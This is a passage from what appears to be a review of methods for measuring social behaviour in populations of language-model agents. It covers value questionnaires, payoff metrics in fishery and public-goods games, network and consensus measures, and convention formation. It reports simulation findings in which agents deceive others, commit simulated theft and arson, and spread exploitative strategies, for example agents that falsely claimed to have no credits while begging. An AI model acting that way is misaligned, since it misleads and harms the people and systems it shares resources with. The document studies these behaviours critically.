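Here n is the number of models, m is the number of conditions, and S is the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. W is 1 if every condition gives the same ranking and averages 1/m if the rankings are random. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 for emancipative values and 0.51 for secular values, compared with 0.25 expected by chance. The top and bottom of the rankings were fairly stable, but one model in the middle moved from 19th place to 4th on emancipative values when its role changed.

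The scores themselves shifted more. Averaged over all models and both dimensions, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.80 when models judged someone else's conduct and 0.57 when they acted as agents. Anyone studying an agent population should therefore be cautious about opinion questionnaires, because agents may choose differently when they have to act.

GYROval has a serious flaw in how it balances the order of answer options. The developers could automatically identify the secular or emancipative option in 141 items. That option came second in 129 of them, and they kept the order fixed. A model that picked the second option 60% of the time regardless of content would score 0.6 × 129/141 + 0.4 × 12/141 = 0.58 on those items. The developers say that a pilot study found no substantial order effects, but they have no record of the study's size or which models it included. A model's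 bias toward the second option could also keep its rank stable, so stable rankings are weaker evidence about values than they appear.

### Two broader proposals

Lin's workflow has six stages: defining the goal, validating the instrument, designing the experiment, running and documenting it, analysing the results, and reporting them within their limits. The worked example concerns "selfhood" in language models, which Lin redefines as how consistently a model refers to itself in its answers. In one item, a user sends an ambiguous request about quantum entanglement, and the model chooses between answering one interpretation, offering several, asking what the user means, and covering everything briefly. Lin reports no data from this example. Other researchers have used many of the individual checks, such as rewording items and testing their structure, but Lin does not test whether following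 the whole workflow makes findings more reliable.

*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) proposes a profile of each AI system, called a "Machine Mindprint". Its dimensions include calibration (whether the system's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to suggestion, and stability across contexts. Researchers could measure resistance to suggestion, for example, by observing how a system responds to a user who is confident but wrong. A "Trust Protocol" would then turn the profiles into decisions about where to use a system. Researchers can use these constructs without assuming that a system has an inner life, and several would suit agents that have to rely on one another. The proposal is a framework, and the abstract mentions no trials on real systems.

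### The dispute over strict invariance

Supporters of human surveys can reply that people often fail the standard of strict invariance too. Welzel rejects this standard, and according to GYROval's summary of the debate, several other researchers also consider it too restrictive for comparing countries. Meuleman and co-authors reply that violations of invariance distort the conclusions. Sokolov found that only one part of Welzel's index, on "pro-choice" attitudes, was equivalent across countries.

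This reply does expose a double standard, because someone who accepts comparisons between countries despite unequal intercepts can't reject comparisons with models for that reason alone. The size of the inequality also matters. If intercepts differ by at most half a point on a five-point scale, a gap of 0.3 between two averages may not reflect the trait at all, but a gap of 2 points must partly reflect it, provided the loadings are equal.

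That proviso is harder to meet with models. Despite its weaknesses, the GPT-4 demonstration also found different loadings, and when loadings differ, a one-point difference in the trait does not mean the same thing in the two groups. Researchers can also defend a comparison between countries that fails the formal test by checking a country's average against its laws or its citizens' conduct. GYROval has no human baseline and no such outside measure. The reply from cross-cultural research therefore justifies comparisons between people and models only where the items work similarly in both, the gap is large and outside evidence supports it.

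The same problem arises when researchers use instruments designed for AI systems to compare models. Suppose a developer has trained one model to verify all information before spending money. On the scale above, that model would seem to trust its peers less than another model does, even if both rely on peers equally when no money is involved.

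## The case for scoring outcomes in games and simulated societies

Two trading agents can score differently on a trust scale and still make the same trades. Some researchers therefore score outcomes instead of traits. They put agents in a situation where choices have known payoffs, such as a fishery that the agents can exhaust, and record what each agent does and what the group ends up with. They then compute an outcome metric, which scores what happened to the whole group.

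This approach suits people who run systems of agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of many AI assistants sharing an online service that limits requests. An assistant that sends as many requests as possible helps its own user, but if every assistant does this, the service gets worse for everyone. The operator needs to know whether that will happen, and can find out without deciding whether the assistants have personalities.

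Scoring outcomes also avoids some of the measurement problems with questionnaires. The researcher writes the payoff rules, so the best and worst possible results are often easy to calculate. A payoff of 10 is also the same amount for a person, a language model or a short program. It is less clear what researchers can infer about agents from the payoffs they earn.

### The standard metrics

Suppose N agents play for T rounds and Rᵢ is agent i's total payoff. In a 2017 study of simulated agents harvesting a shared resource, Julien Perolat and co-authors used four metrics that later researchers have often reused or adapted.

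- Efficiency is the group's payoff per round, (R₁ + … + R_N) / T.
- Equality is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average round in which agents receive their payoffs. A high value means that they were still earning late in the game.
- Peace is the average number of agents free to act. In that study, agents could knock one another out of the game for a while. If five agents play for 100 rounds and lose 50 agent-rounds to attacks, peace is 5 − 50/100 = 4.5.

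The Gini coefficient adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by the total payoff:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

Five agents that earn 10 each have a total of 50 and a Gini coefficient (G) of 0. Five agents that earn 46, 1, 1, 1 and 1 also have a total of 50. Four pairs differ by 45, and the formula counts each pair twice, so G = 360 / (2 × 5 × 50) = 0.72 and equality (1 − G) is 0.28. Reporting only the total would make the two groups look equally successful. The highest possible value of G is (N − 1)/N for N agents, or 0.8 for five, so Gini coefficients from small groups of different sizes are not directly comparable.

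Equality on its own can be just as misleading. In the fishery game that Willis and colleagues used, four agents start with a stock of 16. Each round, an agent takes an eighth of the stock if it fishes with restraint and a quarter if it fishes intensively. If all four show restraint, they take 8 and the stock grows back to 16. If all four fish intensively, nothing is left after the first round. Over 20 rounds, the metrics are as follows.

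| Metric | All show restraint | All fish intensively |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (payoff per round) | 8 | 0.8 |
| Equality | 1 | 1 |
| Sustainability | 10.5 | 1 |
| Survival time | All 20 rounds | 1 round |

Survival time is the number of rounds before the resource runs out or, in some simulations, before the agents die. Here it separates the two groups, but it would not separate agents that fish with restraint from agents that never fish.

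### Payoff as a share of the optimum

Total payoffs from different games are not comparable, so researchers often express them relative to the best possible result. There are two common ways to do so, and they can give very different impressions. In the public goods game used by Willis and colleagues, agents earn 2 each per round if everyone contributes and 1 each if nobody does. Suppose a group averages 1.12. Its payoff is 56% of the optimum, which sounds mediocre. But the group has gained only 0.12 of the 1 point that cooperation could add, or 12%. Willis and colleagues use this second calculation and call it welfare efficiency:

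welfare efficiency = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, divide the agents' total satisfaction at the end of a simulation by the highest total possible. They call this ratio the "price of anarchy". Their simulated city has 225 agents and nine blocks, each with room for 50. An agent's satisfaction depends on ρ, the share of its block that is occupied. It is 2ρ when ρ is at most 0.5, and 1.5 − ρ above that. The optimum is 225, reached when every block holds 25 agents and each agent has a satisfaction of 1.

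In game theory, the price of anarchy instead compares the optimum with the worst equilibrium. An equilibrium is a state in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. One can calculate the ratio from the rules without running any agents. In this city, the agents could crowd into five blocks of 45 and leave four blocks empty. Each agent would then have a satisfaction of 0.6. Moving to another crowded block would lower this to 0.58, and moving to an empty one would lower it to 0.04, so no agent has a reason to move. The total is 135 and the optimum is 225, so the classical price of anarchy is at least 225/135 = 1.67.

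If a simulation ended in that state, Li and colleagues would report 0.6. If it ended at the optimum, they would report 1, while the classical value would still be at least 1.67. Some textbooks invert the classical ratio so that it also lies below 1, but they still use the worst equilibrium rather than the state that one population reached.

Li and colleagues also classified each move by whether it raised or lowered the agent's own satisfaction and the city's total. Models such as o1-mini and o3-mini put themselves first by default but became more altruistic when agents could post on a shared message board. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 favoured the total even when this lowered their own satisfaction, which the researchers attribute to an "inherent altruistic logic". However, the researchers had instructed every agent to consider both its own satisfaction and the total. The experiment shows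 that the models weigh the two differently, but altruism shown after such an instruction may not be inherent.

### From simple learning agents to language models

Perolat and co-authors studied agents that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Such agents often learn together, and a group can do well because its members have adapted to one another. For example, they might all pass on the left and collide with the first newcomer that passes on the right.

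Melting Pot, a test suite from Google DeepMind, checks for this by introducing unfamiliar partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) criticises AI research for relying on "solipsistic metrics", such as scores for perception and cognition, that ignore how systems affect one another. The suite has more than 50 environments, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players must keep a shared river clean. Each test scenario places the agents under test, called the focal population, in an environment with a "background population" of ready-made agents they did not train with (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond the high score*).

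The score is the average payoff of the focal agents, rescaled so that 0 matches the worst baseline and 1 the best. It leaves out the payoffs of the background agents, so a focal population can raise its score by exploiting those agents, and a high score is not necessarily a sign of cooperation.

In 2023, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* found no studies that focused on measuring cooperation in language models, although Melting Pot and similar test suites existed for other agents. Researchers soon built similar environments for language models. In Concordia, a software library from Google DeepMind, agents describe in words what they try to do, and a language model acting as "game master" decides what happens. In GovSim, which Piatti and co-authors introduced in 2024, language-model agents discuss a shared resource such as a fishery and decide how much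 to take from it. GovSim mainly measures how long the resource survives.

Language models also have trouble with unfamiliar partners. Willis and colleagues asked models to write strategies for groups whose members couldn't communicate, and told them not to rely on prearranged schedules. Some strategies from GPT-5 mini still assumed a rota in which, for example, even-numbered players cooperate in even rounds. The other players didn't know about the rota, so they missed their turns, and the strategies then typically punished them by not cooperating.

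### Hundreds of agents, with strategies written as code

In most experiments with language models, researchers prompt each agent for a decision in every round, which takes a lot of compute in large groups. Willis and colleagues instead asked a model once for a complete strategy in words, then had it turned into a program. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had used the same method for the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game. The programs take little compute to run, and researchers can inspect them before deployment, but the agents can't talk or revise their plans.

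The study covered six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each wrote 512 strategies when told to be "collective" and 512 when told to be "exploitative". Willis and colleagues then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 strategies from the same model, varied the share of exploitative ones, and calculated the average payoff over 200 samples of each mixture.

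They used the fishery and the public goods game described above, plus a third game. In the third, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. With four players, the average payoff is 1 if nobody contributes, 0.75 if one does, 2.5 if two do and 2 if all four do. The most cooperative group is therefore not the most successful, and a group with one contributor does worse than a group with none. Gemini and Claude achieved their best results in this game when about half of the strategies were collective. Scoring the cooperation rate would have ranked the groups differently from scoring the payoff.

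In the public goods game, groups of exploitative Claude strategies earned the minimum possible payoff because none of them contributed. DeepSeek's exploitative strategies still produced a good outcome. In the fishery, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 mini came close to the worst possible result unless most of the strategies were collective, while Llama and Mistral did better. But when all the strategies were collective, Claude was the only model whose groups achieved the best result in the fishery at every group size.

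Willis and colleagues conclude in their abstract that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. The fishery results fit this, since Llama and Mistral are the oldest of the six. But the study does not compare successive versions of the same model, so the effect of age can't be separated from the effects of other differences, including developer, size and whether the model reasons at length before answering.

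The older models may also have done better because they followed the instruction less well. Willis and colleagues measured the distance between a model's average collective and average exploitative strategies, relative to the variation within each set. In the public goods game, this distance was 1.4 for Claude and only 0.1 for Mistral, whose strategies hardly changed with the instruction. Mistral agents told to exploit one another may get a tolerable result because the model is poor at exploitation. DeepSeek's good result is also uncertain, because its strategies changed more than any other model's when the researchers reworded the prompt for the public goods game.

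Willis and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users could switch to more successful agents. The simulation began with 512 users spread evenly over the six models and two instructions. In each generation, the 64 most successful users kept their strategies, and the rest copied a model and instruction from other users, favouring those who had earned more. One copy in ten changed at random. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game, with users meeting in groups of 4 or 64.

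| Game | Groups of 4: most common instruction at the end | Welfare efficiency | Groups of 64: most common instruction at the end | Welfare efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Exploitative in all runs | 20% | Exploitative in all runs | 12% |
| Disaster avoidance | Exploitative in all runs | 52% | Exploitative in all runs | 20% |
| Fishery | Collective in all runs | 73% | Exploitative in all runs | 5% |

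In groups of 64, Claude's exploitative strategies won almost every time. They earned more than their competitors but left nearly everyone worse off once they had spread. These strategies would have scored highly on a test of one agent's earnings. The fishery result also reversed with group size. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies group size as a variable in its own right. Willis and colleagues did not systematically tune the settings of this simulation, and they present the results as signs of risk rather than forecasts.

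### Comparing agents with a coin toss

An outcome score is easier to interpret when compared with the score of a simple rule. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) provides such a baseline. In each round, three or four agents decide whether to request one unit of a resource, such as electricity, from a system that can supply one or two units. The system overloads if requests exceed its capacity. Each baseline agent makes a request at random with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N is the number of agents.

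With three agents and one unit, p is 1/3, and an overload requires two or three requests:

3 × (1/3)² × (2/3) + (1/3)³ = 7/27 = 25.9%

For four agents and two units, the baseline rate is 31.25%. Across 43 runs, smaller language models overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds and larger ones in 72.5%. Mori and Johnson conclude that "smarter AI-agents can behave dumber". They also warn that they did not fully control for other differences between the runs, which varied in capacity, number of agents, length and method of adding randomness. Until someone repeats the experiment with these held constant, the 19-point gap is weak evidence that greater capability makes overload more common.

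The comparison with the baseline is stronger, but the payoffs complicate it. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and there is no overload, or if it stays out and there is an overload. Otherwise it loses a point. With three agents and one unit, a single request gives payoffs of +1, −1 and −1. Two requests overload the system and give −1, −1 and +1. The total is −1 in both cases, so the group has no incentive to prefer the safe outcome.

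Selfish agents would make more requests than the baseline. In this version of the game, a request pays off only if both other agents stay out, and staying out pays off only if both others make requests. If all three make requests with the same probability, the equilibrium is for each to do so half the time, and the system then overloads in 50% of rounds. With four agents and two units, the equilibrium overload rate is about 57%. The smaller models' rate of 53.8% is therefore about what agents pursuing the payoffs they were given would produce. Mori and Johnson chose their baseline for system safety, not individual payoff, so an operator can fairly use it to judge whether a system is safe, but it is a less suitable test of whether agents reason well.

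The paper also sorts the agents into three "tribes", called aggressive, conservative and opportunistic. The agents did not communicate or know who the others were, so the tribes are categories of similar behaviour, not groups that the agents formed. Most agents had a prompt that described them as, for example, cautious or optimistic, which may account for some of the differences.

### One society, several rankings

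Larger simulations have no single payoff to score. In *Emergence World*, Emergence AI, which Fortune (2026) describes as an enterprise AI start-up, placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four. Agents could talk, trade, vote and write a constitution. They died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding.

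The developers counted a "crime" whenever an agent succeeded in punching another agent, stealing credits or setting fire to a building. They ignored failed attempts, so an agent that tries to steal but always fails counts as law-abiding. They also gave a punch the same weight as an arson attack. They measured deception separately, using a language model to flag suspicious statements and then checking these against records such as account balances. The table combines figures from the paper with the developers' crime counts as quoted by IFLScience.

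| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | Buildings in common use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 94% |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 | 100% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 | 65% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 24% |

GPT-5 mini's town had the second-lowest crime count and the fewest deceptions, but all ten agents died within a week because they did not do what was needed to survive. Gemini's town had the most crimes, and nobody died. Claude's town had no crimes but had the most confirmed deceptions, at 18, mostly by agents that begged for credits while falsely claiming to have none. That count excludes 11 false statements that were part of experiments the agents had announced.

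Even a ranking by crime depends on whether one counts total crimes or crimes per agent per day. Gemini's agents committed nearly four times as many crimes as Grok's, but Grok's agents were all dead after about four days. Gemini's ten agents had 150 agent-days over the 15 days, so they committed about 4.6 crimes each per day. Grok's ten agents had at most 40 agent-days, so their rate was at least 4.6. The totals therefore differ because Gemini's agents survived longer, not because Grok's agents showed more restraint.

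The number of survivors also distorts the inequality figures. Emergence AI calculates the Gini coefficient over living agents only, and reports 0.59 for the mixed town and 0.48 for Claude's. The highest possible value is 0.67 for the mixed town's three survivors and 0.9 for the ten in Claude's, so the mixed town was close to its maximum, while Claude's was just over half of its own.

The figures come from one representative run of each town. The company ran each version several times and says the broad results were consistent but the numbers varied, and it makes no statistical claims about which model is better. The mixed town has two crime totals, 237 in the paper's breakdown by agent and 352 in the statement to the press. The two totals may come from different runs or different ways of counting.

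In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, the developers attribute the crimes to the time that agents had to develop distinct personalities. This is hard to reconcile with Grok's town, which collapsed within four days. More interestingly, the same models behaved differently depending on which other models shared their town. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. More peaceful neighbours could explain the drop, as the developers suggest, but the lower figure comes from only three Grok agents, who committed ten crimes between them.

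### Ability and willingness

GPT-5 mini's low crime count could mean that its agents were peaceful or that they hardly did anything. Outcome scores are often ambiguous in this way because they reflect both what agents can do and what they are willing to do. Agents may overfish because they are selfish or because they can't work out how fast the stock recovers. They may also cooperate because they haven't noticed that defection would benefit them, and a developer who mistakes this for goodwill may be surprised when a more capable model defects. In a familiar game, the agent may also be reproducing an answer from its training data.

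Group scores can also hide what individuals do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), agents played repeated social dilemmas on a network. Cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it does among people, but individual agents did not behave like individual people. Many combinations of individual strategies can produce the same curve.

One response is to estimate separate abilities from a large set of outcomes. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) introduced a method for this, called a measurement layout. Researchers label each task with its demands and estimate which abilities would best explain an agent's pattern of successes and failures. Tešić and colleagues applied the method to a Melting Pot contest in which 23 teams submitted agents. The organisers tested the agents on 51 scenarios the teams had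 not seen and labelled each scenario with up to 16 social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness and following conventions.

For each submission, the model estimates an ability θⱼ for each demand j and a base chance ρ, which represents success where a demand is absent. The contribution of demand j to scenario i is

λᵢⱼ = ρ if the demand is absent, and θⱼ if it is present

The expected score is the product of these contributions over all the demands, so strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Tešić and colleagues used seven demands. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the agent's ability for reciprocity is 0.5. If a scenario demands only reciprocity, the expected score is 0.9⁶ × 0.5 = 0.27. If it demands none of the seven abilities, the expected score is 0.9⁷ = 0.48. In the model, observed scores can vary around these values.

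The results cast doubt on the contest's ranking. Higher-scoring submissions tended to have a higher base chance, meaning they did well where a scenario made no social demands. Some lower-scoring submissions had higher estimates for reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team had written fixed rules for particular environments, so its agents could win without a general ability to cooperate.

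The estimates themselves should be treated with caution. Time pressure, partner choice and ostracism always occurred in the same scenarios, so the ability labelled "time pressure" could equally be skill at choosing partners. The researchers kept only demands that were associated with lower scores, and did not model differences between environments. If the scenarios that demand forgiveness also happen to have difficult maps, an agent that gets lost will seem unforgiving. The model also predicted scores poorly for several submissions, which the researchers left out of the ability profiles.

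A measurement layout can help separate social skill from general competence, but it does not separate ability from willingness. An agent that can reciprocate but chooses not to gets the same low estimate as one that can't. Some researchers who study cooperation between AI systems therefore propose testing the components directly. They distinguish capabilities (what an agent can do) from propensities (what it tends to do). An agent may be able to deceive others, for example, without being inclined to. Other components include predicting how others will act, keeping a promise to one's own disadvantage, accepting a loss for someone else's benefit and resisting exploitation.

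In the fishery, a researcher could first ask an agent how much the group can take without shrinking the stock. With four agents and 16 units, the answer is 8. If the agent gets this wrong, its overfishing may be a mistake. The researcher could then give all the agents the answer and let them fish. If they still take too much, ignorance of the limit can't explain it.

The proposal also requires evidence that a component affects group outcomes. In GovSim, for example, agents used the resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. Short tests of single components also let researchers vary the wording and setting many times, and an agent may be less likely to recognise them as tests.

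The main risk is that the list of components omits something important, or that an agent's propensities change depending on which other agents it is with, as may have happened with the Grok agents in the mixed town. Researchers would therefore still need to simulate whole groups. They would measure the components first, use them to predict what the group will do, and then check the prediction against the simulation.

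## The case for measuring interaction and collective dynamics

A committee of agents can end up unanimous because its members persuaded one another, or because they all run on the same model and agreed from the start. A questionnaire given at the end and a measure of the committee's success would each produce the same scores in both cases. Some researchers therefore argue that social behaviour consists of how agents change one another, and that instruments should record those changes directly. These researchers measure how far opinions converge, how differently the agents behave, which agents form ties with each other, and how much one agent's statement shifts another's answer.

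Knowing why agents behave alike helps an operator decide what to change. If trading agents copy the earliest bets, hiding those bets should make them more independent. If they bet alike because they had the same training, hiding the bets won't help, and the operator would do better to use a mix of models.

### Spread and diversity

The simplest measure of convergence is the spread of opinions in each round. For N agents with opinions xᵢ and average x̄, the standard deviation is

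s = √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / N]

Measuring convergence requires the starting spread as well as the final one. Agents that finish with a spread of 5 points have converged if they started at 20, but not if the spread was 5 all along.

Opinions on a single scale miss many differences in behaviour. *When is Routing Meaningful?* (2026) adapts a broader measure, hierarchic social entropy, which Tucker Balch proposed for robot swarms in 2000. Researchers first calculate a behavioural distance between each pair of agents, such as the share of test situations in which they act differently. They then put agents into the same cluster if their distance is at most l. If pₖ is the share of agents in cluster k, the entropy at that level is

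H(l) = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

They repeat this for every value of l and add up the results, so the measure is the area under the curve of H(l). *System Neural Diversity* (2023) explains that ordinary entropy ignores the distance between clusters, and that the repetition accounts for it.

Suppose four agents form two pairs. The members of each pair behave identically, and the two pairs act differently in 80% of situations. The pairs form two equal clusters, with an entropy of 1 bit, until l reaches 0.8 and the clusters merge. Hierarchic social entropy is therefore 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the pairs differed in only 20% of situations, it would be 0.2. If three agents behaved identically and the fourth differed from them in 80% of situations, it would be 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65.

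A high diversity score is not necessarily good, since a uniform team may do better on some tasks. Researchers again need a control group to tell whether interaction produced the diversity.

### Ties between agents

Researchers can also treat the population as a network in which a tie from A to B means, for example, that A trusts B or sends B messages. Reciprocity is the share of ties that run in both directions. A common weighted version counts how much of the strength is matched:

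weighted reciprocity = Σ min(wᵢⱼ, wⱼᵢ) / Σ wᵢⱼ

Suppose A's tie to B has a strength of 5, B's tie to A has a strength of 4, and A has an unreturned tie to C with a strength of 1. Two of the three ties are mutual, so reciprocity is 0.67. Weighted reciprocity is (4 + 4)/10 = 0.8.

The clustering coefficient of an agent is the share of pairs among its contacts that are also tied to each other. If an agent has four contacts, there are six such pairs, and three ties among them give a coefficient of 0.5. Modularity describes the whole network and is the share of ties that fall within communities, minus the share expected if each agent kept its number of ties but formed them at random. For example, two groups of three agents, fully connected inside and joined by one tie, have seven ties, six of them internal. The expected share is one half, so modularity is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36.

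*Sentipolis* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured reciprocity and modularity in a simulated town of 25 agents, each with a stored emotional state. After each conversation, both participants updated the strength of their relationship. Across six models, simple reciprocity was between 0.41 and 0.46, weighted reciprocity was between 0.88 and 0.89, and modularity was about 0.22. Fu and colleagues describe the networks as "moderately clustered", but they are referring to modularity, not the clustering coefficient.

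Some of this structure may come from the method. Both participants rated the same conversation, so their ratings were likely to be similar. The communities were stable over time, but Fu and colleagues kept every tie once it had formed, which makes stability more likely. The modularity score also needs to be compared with scores from shuffled networks, because researchers usually look for the division that maximises it, and even a random network then scores above zero. The main network results cover only agents with emotions, so they can't show that emotions produced the pattern.

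### When similar texts count as agreement

Agents mostly interact in words, so researchers often need to decide whether two texts express the same opinion. One method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

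It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) used this measure in debates on 362 topics from a forum where people ask others to change their minds. Two agents based on Llama 3.2 3B debated each topic, one playing an evidence-driven analyst and the other an ethicist focused on values. The similarity of their final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Reza concludes that the agents have a natural tendency to seek consensus.

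That conclusion depends on how unrelated or opposing texts would score. Many embedding models give unrelated texts similarity scores well above 0, and texts on the same topic score higher still, even when they disagree. For example, "The agency should be abolished" and "The agency should not be abolished" differ by only one word. Reza does not name the embedding model or report a baseline. If opposing positions on one topic typically scored 0.75, a score of 0.88 would be (0.88 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 52% of the way from opposition to identical texts, compared with 85% if opposing positions typically scored 0.20.

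The three debates that Reza describes in detail suggest that the baseline may be high. Similarity in them was already between 0.72 and 0.86 after one round, and the debate Reza presents as polarisation ended at 0.77.

The measure does respond to some differences. When two gpt-oss-20B agents were told to be contrarian, many debates ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Scores rose when the moderator's instructions changed from staying neutral to building consensus. Since the debaters' model and personas stayed the same, this comparison is better evidence than the average of 0.88.

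A researcher could establish a baseline by calculating the similarity of final positions from different debates, and of deliberately opposed positions on the same topic. The researcher would also need a control group of agents that have the same personas but never debate. Using other measures alongside embeddings also helps. *Interaction Theater* (2026), a study of a live social network for AI agents, combined embeddings with word overlap and an LLM judge to check whether comments were relevant to posts.

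### Testing for coordination

Agents that coordinate well may have to behave differently from one another, so similarity is a poor measure of coordination. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which ten agents each propose a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The agents can't communicate and don't know the group's size. After each round, they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. If every agent lowers its number when the sum is too high, the group overshoots, and the sum can swing back and forth indefinitely. The group does better if only some agents adjust their numbers.

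Riedl's tests use mutual information, I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. One test compares what the group's current state reveals about its next state with what the individual agents reveal. If V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's deviation from an equal share of the target, then

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Suppose two agents each choose high or low. Each agent's own choices look random, but the pair either always matches or always differs. Whether they match now perfectly predicts whether they will match next time, which is 1 bit of information. Neither agent's choice alone provides any of this information, so S = 1 − 0 = 1. Researchers use the term synergy for information that exists only in the combination.

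Now suppose both agents always repeat the same choice, and the group's state is that choice. The group's current state again provides 1 bit about its next state, but so does each agent's choice, so S = 1 − 2 = −1 even though the agents are perfectly aligned. As Riedl acknowledges, the test can therefore miss synergy in groups whose members also duplicate one another's information.

Short records make mutual information look larger than it is. To correct for this, Riedl divided the data into only two categories, adjusted the estimates and compared the results with shuffled data. One kind of shuffling breaks the link between an agent's identity and its behaviour. Another shifts the agents' records in time, which preserves each agent's pattern but disrupts how the patterns line up across agents.

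Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. The first used plain instructions, the second gave each agent a persona, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The corrected values of S were above zero in all three. However, only about 3.5% of individual groups were significant at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance if there were no synergy. The positive result comes from pooling the groups, so the test is of little use for deciding whether a particular group is coordinated.

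A further test measured how well three agents' numbers together predicted the group's next error. The typical value was around zero in the first two conditions and clearly positive in the third. Riedl interprets this as a change from a collection of individuals to an integrated group. But success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Neither synergy nor alignment alone predicted success, although groups with both did better (p = 0.014).

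*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses the experiment to argue that researchers should test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. The shuffled comparisons are a good way to test them. So far, the evidence that a high score makes a group more effective comes from one guessing game.

### How a population settles on a convention

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on collective dynamics among language-model agents. It uses the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from the same list. If the names match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50, with no reward for agreement across the whole group. Each agent sees a record of its last five interactions,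 but the prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a population.

In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. The experiment measured the success rate, the probability that two agents match at a given time. If the agents had no preferences, this rate would start at about one in ten. In all four models, it rose until every agent used the same letter. Three models reached this point by round 15, and Llama 2 70B took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached consensus.

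To study bias, the researchers reduced the list to two letters, Q and M. They first asked agents with empty memories to choose a letter, 10,000 times for most models, and tested whether the choices differed from an even split. They then ran 40 populations per model and counted how many settled on each letter. No model showed a statistically significant preference at the start, but in every model's populations, one letter won more often.

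The bias appeared in how agents responded to their experience. For Llama 3.1 70B, M accounted for 50.8% of first choices and 56.3% of third choices. An agent that chose M while its partner chose Q, then chose Q while its partner chose M, had a 0.848 probability of choosing M next. With the letters swapped, its probability of choosing Q next was 0.451. The two probabilities would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. As more agents chose M, others were more likely to succeed with it and keep using it.

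Ashery and colleagues conclude that one cannot easily deduce a collective bias from isolated agents. Their own table shows that tests of a single agent can partly predict it. They found the asymmetry by giving one agent different histories, though testing an agent with an empty memory missed it. Some collective biases are also easy to predict. When the list contained the whole alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred.

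The researchers then added agents that always used the other letter, and looked for the smallest share of the population that could overturn an established convention. It ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B, and also depended on which letter was established. The comparison between models is not exact, because the Llama 3 70B agents had a memory of only three interactions, while the other models' agents had a memory of five.

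### How far one agent moves another

Agents can agree without influencing each other, so Yang (2026), in the single-author preprint *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures influence with an experiment on one agent. The agent has an opinion between 0 and 100, sees a neighbour's stated opinion, and states its own updated opinion. Yang varies only the neighbour's opinion and fits a line to the agent's answers. The slope of the line is the coupling, γ. If the neighbour's opinion rises from 20 to 80 and the agent's answer rises by 9 points, γ is 9/60 = 0.15.

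Slopes across five models ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. They were stable over 20 repetitions and when Yang reworded the prompt. But an impersonal number in the prompt had nearly the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, with slopes of 0.50 and 0.47 for DeepSeek. Coupling therefore measures how strongly an agent responds to evidence, and that response may not be specifically social.

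To predict what coupling does to a population, Yang uses the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which sociologists developed for people. Each agent combines its neighbours' current opinions with its own initial opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = γ × (average of neighbours' opinions at t) + (1 − γ) × xᵢ(0)

Take two agents that start at 20 and 80, with a coupling of 0.5. After one round both are at 50. But each is still drawn to its starting point, so the next round takes them to 35 and 65, and the one after that to 42.5 and 57.5. They settle where the equation no longer changes their opinions:

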